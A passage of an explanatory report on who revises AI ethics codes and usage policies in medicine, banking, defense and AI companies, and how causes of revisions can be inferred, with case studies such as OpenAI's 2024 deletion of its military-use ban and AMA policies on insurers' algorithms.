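# How AI ethics codes in medicine, finance and defense, and AI companies' usage policies, get revised

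## What are these codes, and who can change them?

AI ethics codes and usage policies are published rules on how people may use artificial intelligence and how AI systems should behave. Medical associations, bank supervisors, defense ministries and the companies that build AI models write them. Some carry penalties, but many are only advice. Most change at least every few years, because the technology changes and members, customers and governments press for different wording.

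A sectoral code is an AI ethics code for one field, such as medicine, finance or defense, whether or not it is binding. An AI company's usage policy is its set of rules for what customers may do with its products. A company may also publish a behavioral specification, which describes how its model should behave and which its staff use in training or testing the model. A revision is a dated change to the text of any of these documents that alters what the text permits, requires or covers. This report counts editorial changes, such as fixing a typo or renumbering a paragraph, separately. The trigger of a revision is the event or pressure without which the revision would probably not have happened when it did, or in the same form.

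To find out what triggers a revision, a reader needs to know who can change the code or policy and what steps they must take first. Both differ a great deal between a doctors' association and a software company.

### Five documents and their owners

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organization in the United States, has both a Code of Medical Ethics, which opens with a short set of Principles, and policies, which are positions that its House of Delegates has voted for. Outsiders easily confuse the two. "Augmented Intelligence in Health Care", reprinted in an AMA (2026) resolution file, is one of the policies.

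Under the AMA's *CEJA rules for review of membership*, the Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs (CEJA) can, after offering a hearing, censure, suspend or place on probation a physician who violates the Principles, or expel them in serious cases. These penalties affect AMA membership, not the right to practice. The AMA generally has no legal authority to investigate individual cases and directs complaints to state licensing boards. The preamble to the AMA Principles describes them as "not laws, but standards of conduct". However, *Toward More Effective Self-Regulation in Medicine*, a Bioethics Today article written in the AMA's voice, says every state refers to the Code, in whole or in part, as a standard of professional conduct. If so, a change to the Code can affect doctors who never joined the AMA.

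Policy on AI from the AMA's House of Delegates has less authority. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy opposing insurers' use of AI in place of physician review when they decide what to cover. The policy commits the AMA to lobby for that position, but insurers can ignore it. Under bylaws the delegates approved at the same meeting, AMA policy does not in itself bind even the medical societies that send delegates.

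The AMA's *HOD Reference Manual* sets out the steps for changing House policy. A delegate submits a resolution, alone or for a medical society, at least 45 days before the meeting. AMA members comment online for three weeks, and then a seven-member committee holds a hearing open to the press and interested outsiders. The committee can recommend that the House adopt the proposal, adopt it with amendments, refer it for study or a board decision, or reject it (Berg, 2023, *Doctors’ passion to reshape medicine is how AMA policy gets made*). The House then debates and votes, usually by simple majority. The ethics texts have their own rules. CEJA writes the opinions in the Code, and delegates can ask it to reconsider or withdraw one but cannot force it to. Amending the Principles requires the support of two-thirds of those voting, and the wording must have been introduced at the previous meeting.

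Bank supervisors issue guidance. The current US example concerns model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wrote it together. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they excluded generative AI and agentic AI. A bank can hardly breach the guidance, because the OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing it, that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Only the agencies can change the text. US law generally makes an agency take public comments before it adopts a binding rule, but guidance is exempt, so agencies can choose whether to consult. When they do, they publish a draft or a list of questions, collect written answers and then issue a final version.

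The military enforces its directives through the chain of command. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to every organization within the US Department of Defense. With a few listed exceptions, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and of three again before fielding. A program office that skipped these approvals would answer to its superiors. Outsiders have no vote on the text. The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy originated the current version, and the Deputy Secretary approved it. A president can order a new version, as one did in June 2026.

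AI companies' usage policies apply to people because they use the companies' products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use its Claude models through another firm's app. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. Anthropic revises the policy itself, without a customer vote.

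OpenAI's Model Spec is a behavioral specification. It describes how a model should respond to people's requests, whereas a usage policy sets out what people may do with the model. When a model departs from the Model Spec, the failure is a defect for OpenAI to correct, in the model or sometimes in the wording, and nobody loses an account. OpenAI decides on changes and publishes the new text.

| Document | Whom it binds | On a breach | Who changes it, and how | What the public sees |
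|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional ethics policy (AMA) | Members, for the Principles; the AMA's own leadership, for House policy | Up to expulsion for violating the Principles; no penalty attached to House policy | Delegates, by vote on a resolution; CEJA, for ethics opinions | Proposals, summaries of testimony, results |
| Regulator's guidance (US model risk guidance) | Nobody, strictly; it is advice to banks | No supervisory criticism | The agencies jointly, with or without a consultation | The final text, stated reasons, comments if the agencies asked for any |
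| Military directive (3000.09) | All Defense Department organizations | A matter for the chain of command | Senior officials, by a signed reissue | The new text, its date and approving official |
| Usage policy (Anthropic) | Everyone who uses the products | Warning to loss of access | The company, by editing its page | The current page and any notice of changes |
| Behavioral specification (OpenAI's Model Spec) | No customer; it sets a target for the model | The company corrects the model or the text | The company, by publishing a new version | The new text and any changelog |

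### Speed and visibility

Suppose an AI diagnostic tool fails badly in a hospital in early May. An AI company could edit its usage policy the same afternoon. The House of Delegates, by contrast, meets each June and November, according to the AMA's *Proceedings from past HOD Annual & Interim Meetings*, and by early May the ordinary deadline for June has passed. A delegate could still submit a late resolution, which needs the agreement of two-thirds of those voting to be heard, or an emergency resolution once the meeting has opened, which needs three-quarters. Otherwise the matter waits until November. An amendment to the Principles introduced then could pass the following June at the earliest, some 13 months after the failure.

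Voting bodies can also fail to agree. MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns* describes an annual meeting where delegates could not agree on a report and two resolutions on AI, and postponed the decision until November. One dispute was over whether the AMA should prefer the term "augmented intelligence".

The slow procedure leaves a paper trail both before and after a hearing. A proposal to modify the AMA's AI policy, filed in May 2024, gives the date of receipt, an estimated cost of under $1,000, and the proposed wording, including a clause calling for the AI principles to be reassessed at regular intervals (AMA, 2024). The AMA's *Report of Reference Committee on Ethics and Bylaws* (2026) records unanimous online support for a resolution on AI in physician-led care teams, along with a failed amendment to mention physician leadership explicitly in the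 first clause. The report does not name the person who offered the amendment, but it explains that the committee rejected the change because it thought the addition would narrow the instruction.

A revision can be slow and still not leave that kind of record. The bank guidance replaced a 15-year-old text with little explanation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that put it into effect, cites "supervisory experience and industry feedback" along with advances in modeling. Neither that letter nor the OCC's bulletin names any bank or trade group that gave feedback or describes what any of them asked for. A consultation would have recorded much of this, since agencies normally publish the comments they receive with the senders' names. In April 2026 the agencies said they planned a consultation of this kind, a request for information on banks'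 use of AI.

The military directive's front page lists the effective date, the approving official and the text it cancels. The debate among offices beforehand stays private, so the public tends to learn about pressure on the wording from other sources. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary with concerns about a rapid update, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. The letter is public because the senator published it, but it gave him no power over the directive's wording.

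When a company revises its policy by editing a web page, it can leave less of a record than any other kind of revision. The company may publish a blog post with reasons, a one-line changelog, or only the new wording, in which case the old wording survives only if somebody saved a copy. Anthropic's standing explanation is that it updates its policy as its technology and the associated risks evolve, or as it learns of unanticipated risks. That is reasonable, but it would fit almost any edit.

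### Reissue, amendment, supplement, withdrawal and changed practice

A reissue replaces the whole document. The first page of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 has a line headed "Reissues and Cancels", and the Federal Reserve's letter lists the letters it supersedes. Reissues are easy to date, but the new text usually doesn't mark what changed, so readers have to go through the tedious work of comparing the two versions. A large reissue may tighten one requirement while loosening another.

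An amendment changes specific passages and leaves the rest alone. The AMA is strictest about this. A resolution to modify policy should cite the policy's number and identify the passages it would change, and delegates may amend a policy only if the resolution or report before them has "opened" it. Someone tracing a phrase can often find the meeting where it was added.

A supplement adds a new document and leaves the original text unchanged. In 2025 the OCC issued a bulletin telling community banks that its existing model risk guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. A small bank that read only the guidance could have taken on more work than one that also read the bulletin. Similarly, the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Policy can issue guidance on carrying out Directive 3000.09 without revising the directive. Anthropic may sign contracts that tailor its use restrictions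 to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic discloses on its public page that such contracts can exist, but doesn't include their terms there.

Withdrawal takes a text out of force. It often happens alongside a reissue, so the two are easy to confuse. The OCC's April 2026 bulletin rescinded four documents. New guidance directly replaced only one of them, the general guidance of 2011. The other three, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, had no direct replacement. At the AMA, every House policy comes up for review after ten years, when the House decides whether to keep or rescind it. If delegates reaffirm a policy earlier, the ten years start again, so the record can show a dated vote on a text that did not change.

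The hardest case is when practice changes but the text doesn't. Anthropic's policy gives the company a range of responses to a suspected violation, and it could move from warnings to suspensions without editing the policy. Its automatic safeguards may also block requests that break no rule, while approved users in fields such as cybersecurity can apply for adjusted safeguards. So what a customer can do depends partly on settings outside the policy. Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials could come to accept less judgment as appropriate without changing that wording. Such changes don't count as revisions because the text stays the same, but they can matter as much to the people affected. Outsiders usually find out about them late, through a contract, a lawsuit or the product's behavior.

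## How can one tell what caused a revision?

People who follow these codes usually put a revision down to one of seven triggers:

- An incident, such as a diagnostic tool missing tumors or a criminal using a model in an attack.
- A new capability. In August 2021 OpenAI added information about code generation to its rules, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).
- A change of government or a political order, like the presidential memorandum of June 2026 that told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09.
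- Pressure from customers or lobbyists. The Federal Reserve cited "industry feedback" when it replaced its guidance to banks.
- A change in the law. OpenAI edited its policies in January 2025 to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", though its changelog doesn't name a law.
- Protest by staff or the public. Thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon project that would use Google's AI to analyze drone footage, as NBC San Diego recounts.
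- A scheduled review, such as the one the AMA gives each House policy after ten years.

Several of these causes can contribute to one revision, because its timing and content may have different causes. Suppose a medical association reopens its AI policy because ten years have passed, and its members add a clause against automated insurance denials because they are angry about such denials. Someone who asks only why the revision came that year won't learn why the members added the clause.

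### Stated, documented and inferred triggers

A stated trigger is the reason the issuing body gives for a revision. The people who give it know what happened, but they also care how the change looks. "Clarity", for example, is easy to give as a reason and hard to disprove. A stated trigger deserves more weight when it is specific or when it embarrasses the issuing body.

A revision's trigger is documented when a record, such as an order, a resolution, a consultation response or a court filing, shows what prompted the change. The June 2026 memorandum is an unusually clear case, since the president ordered the update and set a deadline. Other records are much harder to interpret. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract file that the news site The Intercept got by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the US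 law on access to government records. In the file, the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the file was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. But The Intercept had requested only executed contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the file was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The file is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but it doesn't yet show that OpenAI accepted it, so it would be weak evidence for the cause of any later change in OpenAI's rules.

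An inferred trigger is one that observers deduce from timing or circumstance. For company policies, inferred triggers are often the only kind available, because companies rarely publish drafts or minutes. The inference may well be right, but the same facts usually fit more than one explanation.

### Four tests

The first step is to compare the old and new wording side by side. Otherwise it's easy to explain a change that never happened, or to miss one that did. A complete rewrite can hide an important deletion among hundreds of harmless edits, and a phrase that seems to be missing may have moved to another clause. The old text can also be hard to recover. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) on an unrelated website bans "activity that has high risk of physical harm" but omits the examples under that heading, including the one about the military. A reader with only that copy could conclude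 that OpenAI had never banned military use.

Comparing the date of a revision with the dates of candidate events rules out some possible causes. But in AI something relevant happens nearly every week, so almost any revision will have a plausible event just before it. Later events can't always be ruled out either, since people change rules in anticipation of a product launch or a contract they hope to win. The date of the revision can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's latest usage policy took effect on November 20, 2026, but its changelog entry is dated October 21. An incident on November 1 would precede the effective date but come too late to have caused the change.

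If a draft with the same wording predates an event, the event didn't produce that wording. This is fairly easy to check for the AMA, because its resolutions carry a date of receipt. But the event may still explain the timing, since a draft can go unused for years until an event gets it adopted. An earlier draft may also have existed even if none is public.

The last test is whether the changed clause is related to the supposed cause. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and the company then rewrites its rules on election advertising, the advice is a poor explanation for the change. The test is unreliable when the new clause is broad enough to fit any cause, or when officials answer a scandal with whatever proposal they had ready. If a narrower change would have solved the problem, the rest of the change needs a separate explanation.

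### What political science predicts about timing

Political scientists have long asked why governments act on decades-old problems when they do. John Kingdon's answer, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as needing attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often long before anyone important is interested. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration and the public mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's "policy window" as an often fleeting opportunity to join the streams. If Kingdon is right, a revision should come when a window opens, whether or not the problem has just got worse, and its text may well have been written before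 the event that led to its adoption. Some windows are predictable, such as a scheduled review or a new administration taking office.

Thomas Birkland developed one part of Kingdon's account, the focusing event. *After Disaster* uses the term for sudden calamities, such as earthquakes and oil spills, that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. On this account, revisions should come soon after some visible disasters, but not all. Birkland found that the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, while the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and the politics were already polarized. The oil spill also shows how the draft test can mislead, because Congress had been arguing over legislation for years before the tanker ran aground, yet the spill still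 broke the deadlock.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at much longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that policy on an issue often barely changes for years, while a small group of specialists controls it and most outsiders accept the group's view of the issue. Then critics change how people see the issue, or take it to a different committee, court or agency, and policy changes a great deal in a short time. Their account predicts long quiet periods broken by short bursts of large revisions, with new participants arriving before each burst. In nuclear power, one of their main cases, US utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, so dating the industry's decline from the accident would put its start too late.

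The bank guidance was replaced after 15 years, which looks like the pattern Baumgartner and Jones describe, although one long gap is weak evidence for it. Company policies fit less well. All three theories come from the study of governments, where many people have to agree to a change, whereas a few executives can rewrite a company's policy whenever they like. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries from February 2021 to October 2026, ten of them in the first two years, which looks more like a young company tinkering than a long period of stability.

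### OpenAI's edit of January 10, 2024

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy named "military and warfare" and the development of weapons among the physically dangerous activities it banned. The new version banned using the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example, and no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

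Comparing the two texts shows fairly clearly that OpenAI loosened its policy. The new version names harmful acts instead of a whole field of activity. An army that wanted help with procurement paperwork would have struggled to get past the old wording but has no obvious difficulty with the new. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new text leaves OpenAI room to support military operations that don't directly involve developing weapons.

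One could argue in OpenAI's defense that the ban never covered harmless military work, since "military and warfare" stood under a heading about physical harm. But OpenAI had passed up a chance to say so. In March 2023 an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the US military, talked publicly about using tools like ChatGPT. When a reporter for The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) asked OpenAI how it would enforce its policy in that case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

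OpenAI first explained the revision as a matter of clarity. Its changelog entry for the day reads, in part, "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember, now that ordinary users could build GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

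In a later email Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it planned to create with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict published a fuller version, in which OpenAI said it "was not clear" whether its old policies would have allowed such work. On January 16 Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave a similar account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). Makanju said many people thought the "blanket prohibition on military" ruled out uses that OpenAI wanted to see, mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans, and described the deletion as part of a broader update.

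These explanations are compatible. OpenAI could have rewritten the page for clarity and removed this phrase for the sake of Pentagon work. But clarity alone doesn't explain the deletion well, because the new text was less clear about which military uses OpenAI allowed. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the old policy plainly disallowed military activity, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. Almost three years later, the changelog entry for that day still lists only clarity and guidance as reasons, so a reader who relied on it would not learn that the military clause had been removed.

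Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted defense contracts. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower restriction could let OpenAI into the "lucrative market of defense tech". Suchman and Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. The Washington Times (2024) concluded only that OpenAI had changed its rules so that its existing work with the Defense Department could go ahead.

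DARPA (2023) announced its AI Cyber Challenge on August 9, 2023, five months before the edit. OpenAI was one of four AI companies lending technology and expertise to the two-year competition to build systems that automatically find and fix software flaws. So OpenAI had publicly agreed to work with a Pentagon agency while its policy still banned "military and warfare". This timing supports the company's second explanation, but doesn't explain why OpenAI waited until January.

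The GPT Store, a marketplace for customized chatbots, fits the date much better. It opened on January 10, the day of the revision, as OODA Loop noted, and Felix had mentioned people building GPTs. A new marketplace is a good reason to rewrite the rules that day, but not to delete a ban on military use.

OpenAI announced its large contract, a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, in June 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. In April 2024 a spokesperson was still saying that the company had sold no tools to the Defense Department, according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024). The 17-month gap between the revision and the announcement weakens the critics' case but doesn't refute it, because a company can permit military use well before it has a military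 customer. OpenAI had also given a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar in October 2023, where AI firms described what they could offer.

Microsoft's role complicates the argument that OpenAI removed its ban on military use for money. Gizmodo, summarizing a Wired report based on unnamed sources, wrote that the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service in 2023. Microsoft held that its own terms governed that service. If so, the Pentagon could already use the models despite OpenAI's ban, and removing the ban mattered most for deals OpenAI wanted to make directly.

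No draft of OpenAI's January 2024 policy is public. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of military AI contract papers, but these come from deals first signed in July 2025, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI also introduced new Terms of Use and a new Privacy Policy on January 31, 2024. This fits Makanju's account of a broad update but doesn't show how OpenAI came to remove the military phrase. A lawyer may have dropped it while shortening a list, or executives may have discussed the Pentagon and decided to remove it.

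Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years and often gave feedback on military usage policies, is the closest thing to an inside witness. She argued in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that vague and frequently changed policies let AI companies' leaders preserve "optionality". That motive is believable, and Shoker was well placed to see it, but her essay draws only on public reporting and so gives no inside account of the January 2024 decision.

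One test is whether a revision is broader than its supposed cause required. If the DARPA competition had been OpenAI's only concern, one sentence exempting defensive cybersecurity would have been enough. OpenAI instead removed the whole category from its prohibitions, which also allowed military logistics, data analysis and ordinary coding. Its 2026 policy, which requires the company's approval for national security uses, shows that it could have written a conditional rule. This is the critics' best evidence. Felix's statement that the company wanted "the ability to have these discussions" also suggests that it wanted more than permission for one project. However, OpenAI was replacing specific prohibitions with short general principles, and an exemption for one competition would have been out of place among them.

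Most likely, the general rewrite, perhaps hastened by the GPT Store, determined the timing, and OpenAI's wish to work with the Pentagon explains why the words were removed. In Kingdon's terms, the rewrite was the policy window. Birkland's theory explains little here because nobody has identified a disaster that forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI gave national security work as a reason, and DARPA's announcement lends this some support by showing that the collaboration came before the revision. The link to future contracts is still an inference. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue or thought that some military work was worth doing, and the public evidence can't distinguish between these motives. Internal emails or dated drafts might, if a court case ever makes them public.

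## Why have codes for AI in medicine been revised?

Most of the recent changes to medical ethics codes for AI were made because of language models. A separate group of clauses in the American Medical Association's (AMA) policy came from doctors' anger at insurers. The change of US administration explains much of the timing of the latest revision at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Two well-known failures of medical algorithms, one involving racial bias and the other a sepsis alarm, have had less visible influence.

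Three other bodies have revised or added to their rules since 2018: the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations; the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency; and England's Department of Health and Social Care. The department wrote a code of conduct for companies that want to supply data-driven technology to the National Health Service (NHS).

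| Date | Issuer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | AMA | First policy on AI |
| September 2018 | England | Initial code of conduct, with ten principles |
| February 2019 | England | Shorter, reordered code |
| June 2019 | AMA | New positions on regulation and payment |
| October 2019 | WMA | First statement on AI |
| January 2021 | England | Guide with twelve principles updates the code |
| June 2021 | WHO | First guidance on AI for health |
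| September 2022 | FDA | Final guidance on decision support software, which treats more of it as a device |
| June 2023 | AMA | Call for oversight of insurers' AI; study of language models |
| January 2024 | WHO | Supplement on large multimodal models |
| November 2024 | AMA | Broad policy that includes generative AI and insurers |
| October 2025 | WMA | New statement replaces that of 2019 |
| January 2026 | FDA | Revised guidance, which relaxes enforcement for some software |
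| June 2026 | AMA | Policies on insurers' tools, autonomous AI and evidence |
| October 2026 | AMA | Governance framework for AI agents |

### Language models

The WHO's case is the simplest because it revised its guidance to cover a new technology. Its 2021 guidance set out six general principles. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and 14 months later the WHO published a supplement, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), about large multimodal models, which can process text, images and video. According to Down To Earth's *Rapid adoption of AI-driven models underscores need to weigh out their benefits*, the WHO noted that people had taken up these models faster than any earlier consumer technology. The supplement has more than 40 recommendations and covers five uses, which Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance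 guidance for large multi-modal models* lists. They include answering patients' written questions and helping people investigate their own symptoms, and people were already using ChatGPT for both. The stated reason for the revision needs little checking, because the supplement is entirely about the new technology. The WHO could also move fairly fast, since an expert group wrote the text and governments didn't have to vote on it.

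The World Medical Association (WMA) revised its policy on AI almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2025, delegates from 54 national associations met in Porto and adopted 21 policies (World Medical Association, 2025), including the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). They also rescinded its predecessor, the *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019). Many doctors' groups prefer the term "augmented intelligence" because it implies that the software assists a doctor. The new statement keeps that idea but accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, provided that humans remain accountable. Adding "artificial" to the title fits this change, since "augmented" doesn't describe software that works independently.

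The WMA said it was revising its statement because AI is rapidly transforming every sector, which is true but vague. The wording on independent tasks suggests that delegates were responding to what AI in general could now do, not only to chatbots. The WMA didn't need a new text just to cover chatbots, because the 2019 statement already listed natural language processing among its examples of AI.

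The AMA's first two rounds of AI policy, in 2018 and 2019, came before ChatGPT existed. In 2018 the AMA cited growing interest in AI and a range of concerns about its design and use. Its policy called for AI tools that are transparent, meet standards of reproducibility, address bias and protect privacy. In 2019 delegates added more practical positions. Miliard reported in *AMA develops new policies around physician use of AI* that they wanted regulation to depend on the risk of harm and the benefit, and supported payment for AI systems that comply with the law. The AMA was filling in the details of a new subject, which is enough to explain these changes without a scandal.

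AMA delegates first took up language models in June 2023, when they asked for a study of the models and the medical advice they generate. The trustees reported back in June 2024, but delegates could not agree at that meeting and postponed the decision. They adopted a broad policy that November, about two years after ChatGPT's release. The debate over terminology probably added only five months, and most of the delay came from commissioning the study and waiting a year for it.

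In June 2026 the delegates went further and told the AMA to work with developers and regulators on standards for showing the evidence behind an AI recommendation. In a report to them, the AMA's science council had warned of opaque reasoning and of confabulations, or plausible but false statements, in generative models (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The delegates also recommended that doctors get training before using AI to write clinical notes, because an error in a note can interfere with later care.

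Another June 2026 policy concerns AI that acts with little or no supervision. The AMA is to lobby for laws requiring such tools to work at the treating physician's direction and to come with auditable safety data. Utah was running a pilot of autonomous prescribing, and this may well have prompted the policy, which lists prescribing among the functions it covers. That is only a guess, however. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, attacked the pilot in a newspaper op-ed, but he did so after the meeting, so the op-ed isn't evidence of why delegates voted as they did.

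Doctors also have a professional interest in these rules, because a law that keeps AI under a physician's direction protects them from a competitor as well as protecting patients from unsupervised software. The delegates acknowledged this when they asked for a study of how licensing autonomous AI would affect the profession as well as its patients. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* presents a policy against licensing AI as a physician. *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that the AMA then released a governance framework on October 16, 2026, for AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own. The release fell between the June and November meetings of the House of Delegates, so the AMA can evidently publish guidance on a new kind of product without waiting for the next vote.

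### Insurers' denials

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the system was simple sorting software rather than AI and that the reviews took place after treatment. In June AMA delegates called for more oversight of AI in prior authorization, the process by which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. In November patients' families sued UnitedHealth over an algorithm that estimates how long older patients need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

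Denials of care appear to have prompted the AMA's clauses on insurers, judging by their timing and subject, and the AMA gives the same reason. In 2026, when it announced its policy against replacing physician review, it cited health plans' growing use of AI. When an insurer uses an algorithm to deny care, the AMA wants the doctor and patient to receive the tool's clinical logic, sources of evidence and version history. It also wants the tool audited at least once a year, and again whenever the insurer makes a material change to the model or its training data, or when clinical guidelines change. Tying audits to changes in the software resembles the FDA's approach to some AI devices, for which it approves change plans in advance.

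But doctors were fighting insurers over prior authorization long before anyone used AI for it. At the June 2024 meeting, MDedge reported, delegates adopted new policies on prior authorization but put off a resolution about insurers' use of AI to decide what care is medically necessary. If insurers stopped using algorithms, the AMA would probably still want most of the same disclosures. Insurers' use of algorithms therefore explains specific demands, such as the version history, better than it explains doctors' wider campaign over prior authorization.

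Insurers have no seat in the House of Delegates, so the votes reflect only one side of this dispute. Insurers have responded in press statements and court papers, mostly by denying that the software makes the decision. If that's right, a rule against substituting AI for physician review would require little change from them. The disclosure and audit rules would require more, whoever makes the final decision.

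### England's code

England's code began with worries about data. When the UK government announced it in September 2018, it promised to protect patient data and get the NHS a good deal from technology companies. *UK Government publishes draft Code of Conduct* (2018), from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, linked the code to "unfortunate headlines" about data sharing, a reasonable inference from its content. According to Computer Weekly, the government also promised to update the code regularly to keep pace with the market.

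The first update, five months later, was largely editorial by this report's definition. The official press release presented it as a new code, as did the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Government 'Code of Conduct for data-driven health and care technology'* (2019). SCL's *Updated Code of Conduct for use of AI in NHS systems published* clarified that officials had mainly shortened and reordered the principles, and replaced references to the EU's data protection regulation with references to Britain's Data Protection Act 2018. Both laws had been in force since May 2018, before the first version of the code, so the new references did not reflect a recent change in the law. The press release overstated the change, whereas OpenAI removed a ban in January 2024 without announcing it.

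In January 2021 the department published a guide with twelve principles, which LexBlog described as containing a number of updates to the code. According to AI Standards Hub's *A guide to good practice for digital and data-driven health technologies*, the guide was meant to help innovators understand what the NHS looks for when it buys technology, so that they could design products to meet those criteria from the start. The NHS was refining its instructions to suppliers, which is enough to explain the revision without an incident or a new kind of AI.

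### Two famous failures

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* in *Science* in October 2019. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for programs that offer extra help, such as more nursing attention. The researchers used records from a large academic hospital to compare the risk score the algorithm gave each patient with how sick the patient was. The records covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

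At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment in the program, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. The disparity arose because the developers had chosen to predict how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so the algorithm could predict costs accurately and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the developer on a version that also predicted health, the bias fell by 84%.

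This study does not explain the earliest bias clauses in medical codes. In June 2018, 16 months before the study came out, the AMA asked developers to address bias and avoid worsening health disparities. The WMA adopted its first statement in the same month as the study, too soon for the study to have shaped it. The clearest citation is outside these codes, in a binding rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services. The department cited the study in August 2022, when it proposed barring health programs that receive federal money from discriminating through clinical algorithms. It completed the rule in May 2024, four and a half years after the study.

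The other failure involved a model that warned hospitals of sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. Epic, a leading seller of electronic health records, offered the model, and until 2021 only Epic had validated it, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. The model scored patients every 15 minutes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

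The results, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021, were bad. One standard measure is the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts would have been correct. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it.

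Fifteen months later, the FDA listed sepsis alarms among the software it regards as medical devices. Judging whether the study influenced that decision requires knowing what else the FDA was deciding.

### The FDA draws a stricter line in 2022

Clinical decision support software gives health professionals information or advice about a patient. In 2016 Congress took some of it out of the FDA's hands through the 21st Century Cures Act. Under the act, such a program is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

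- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as lab results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
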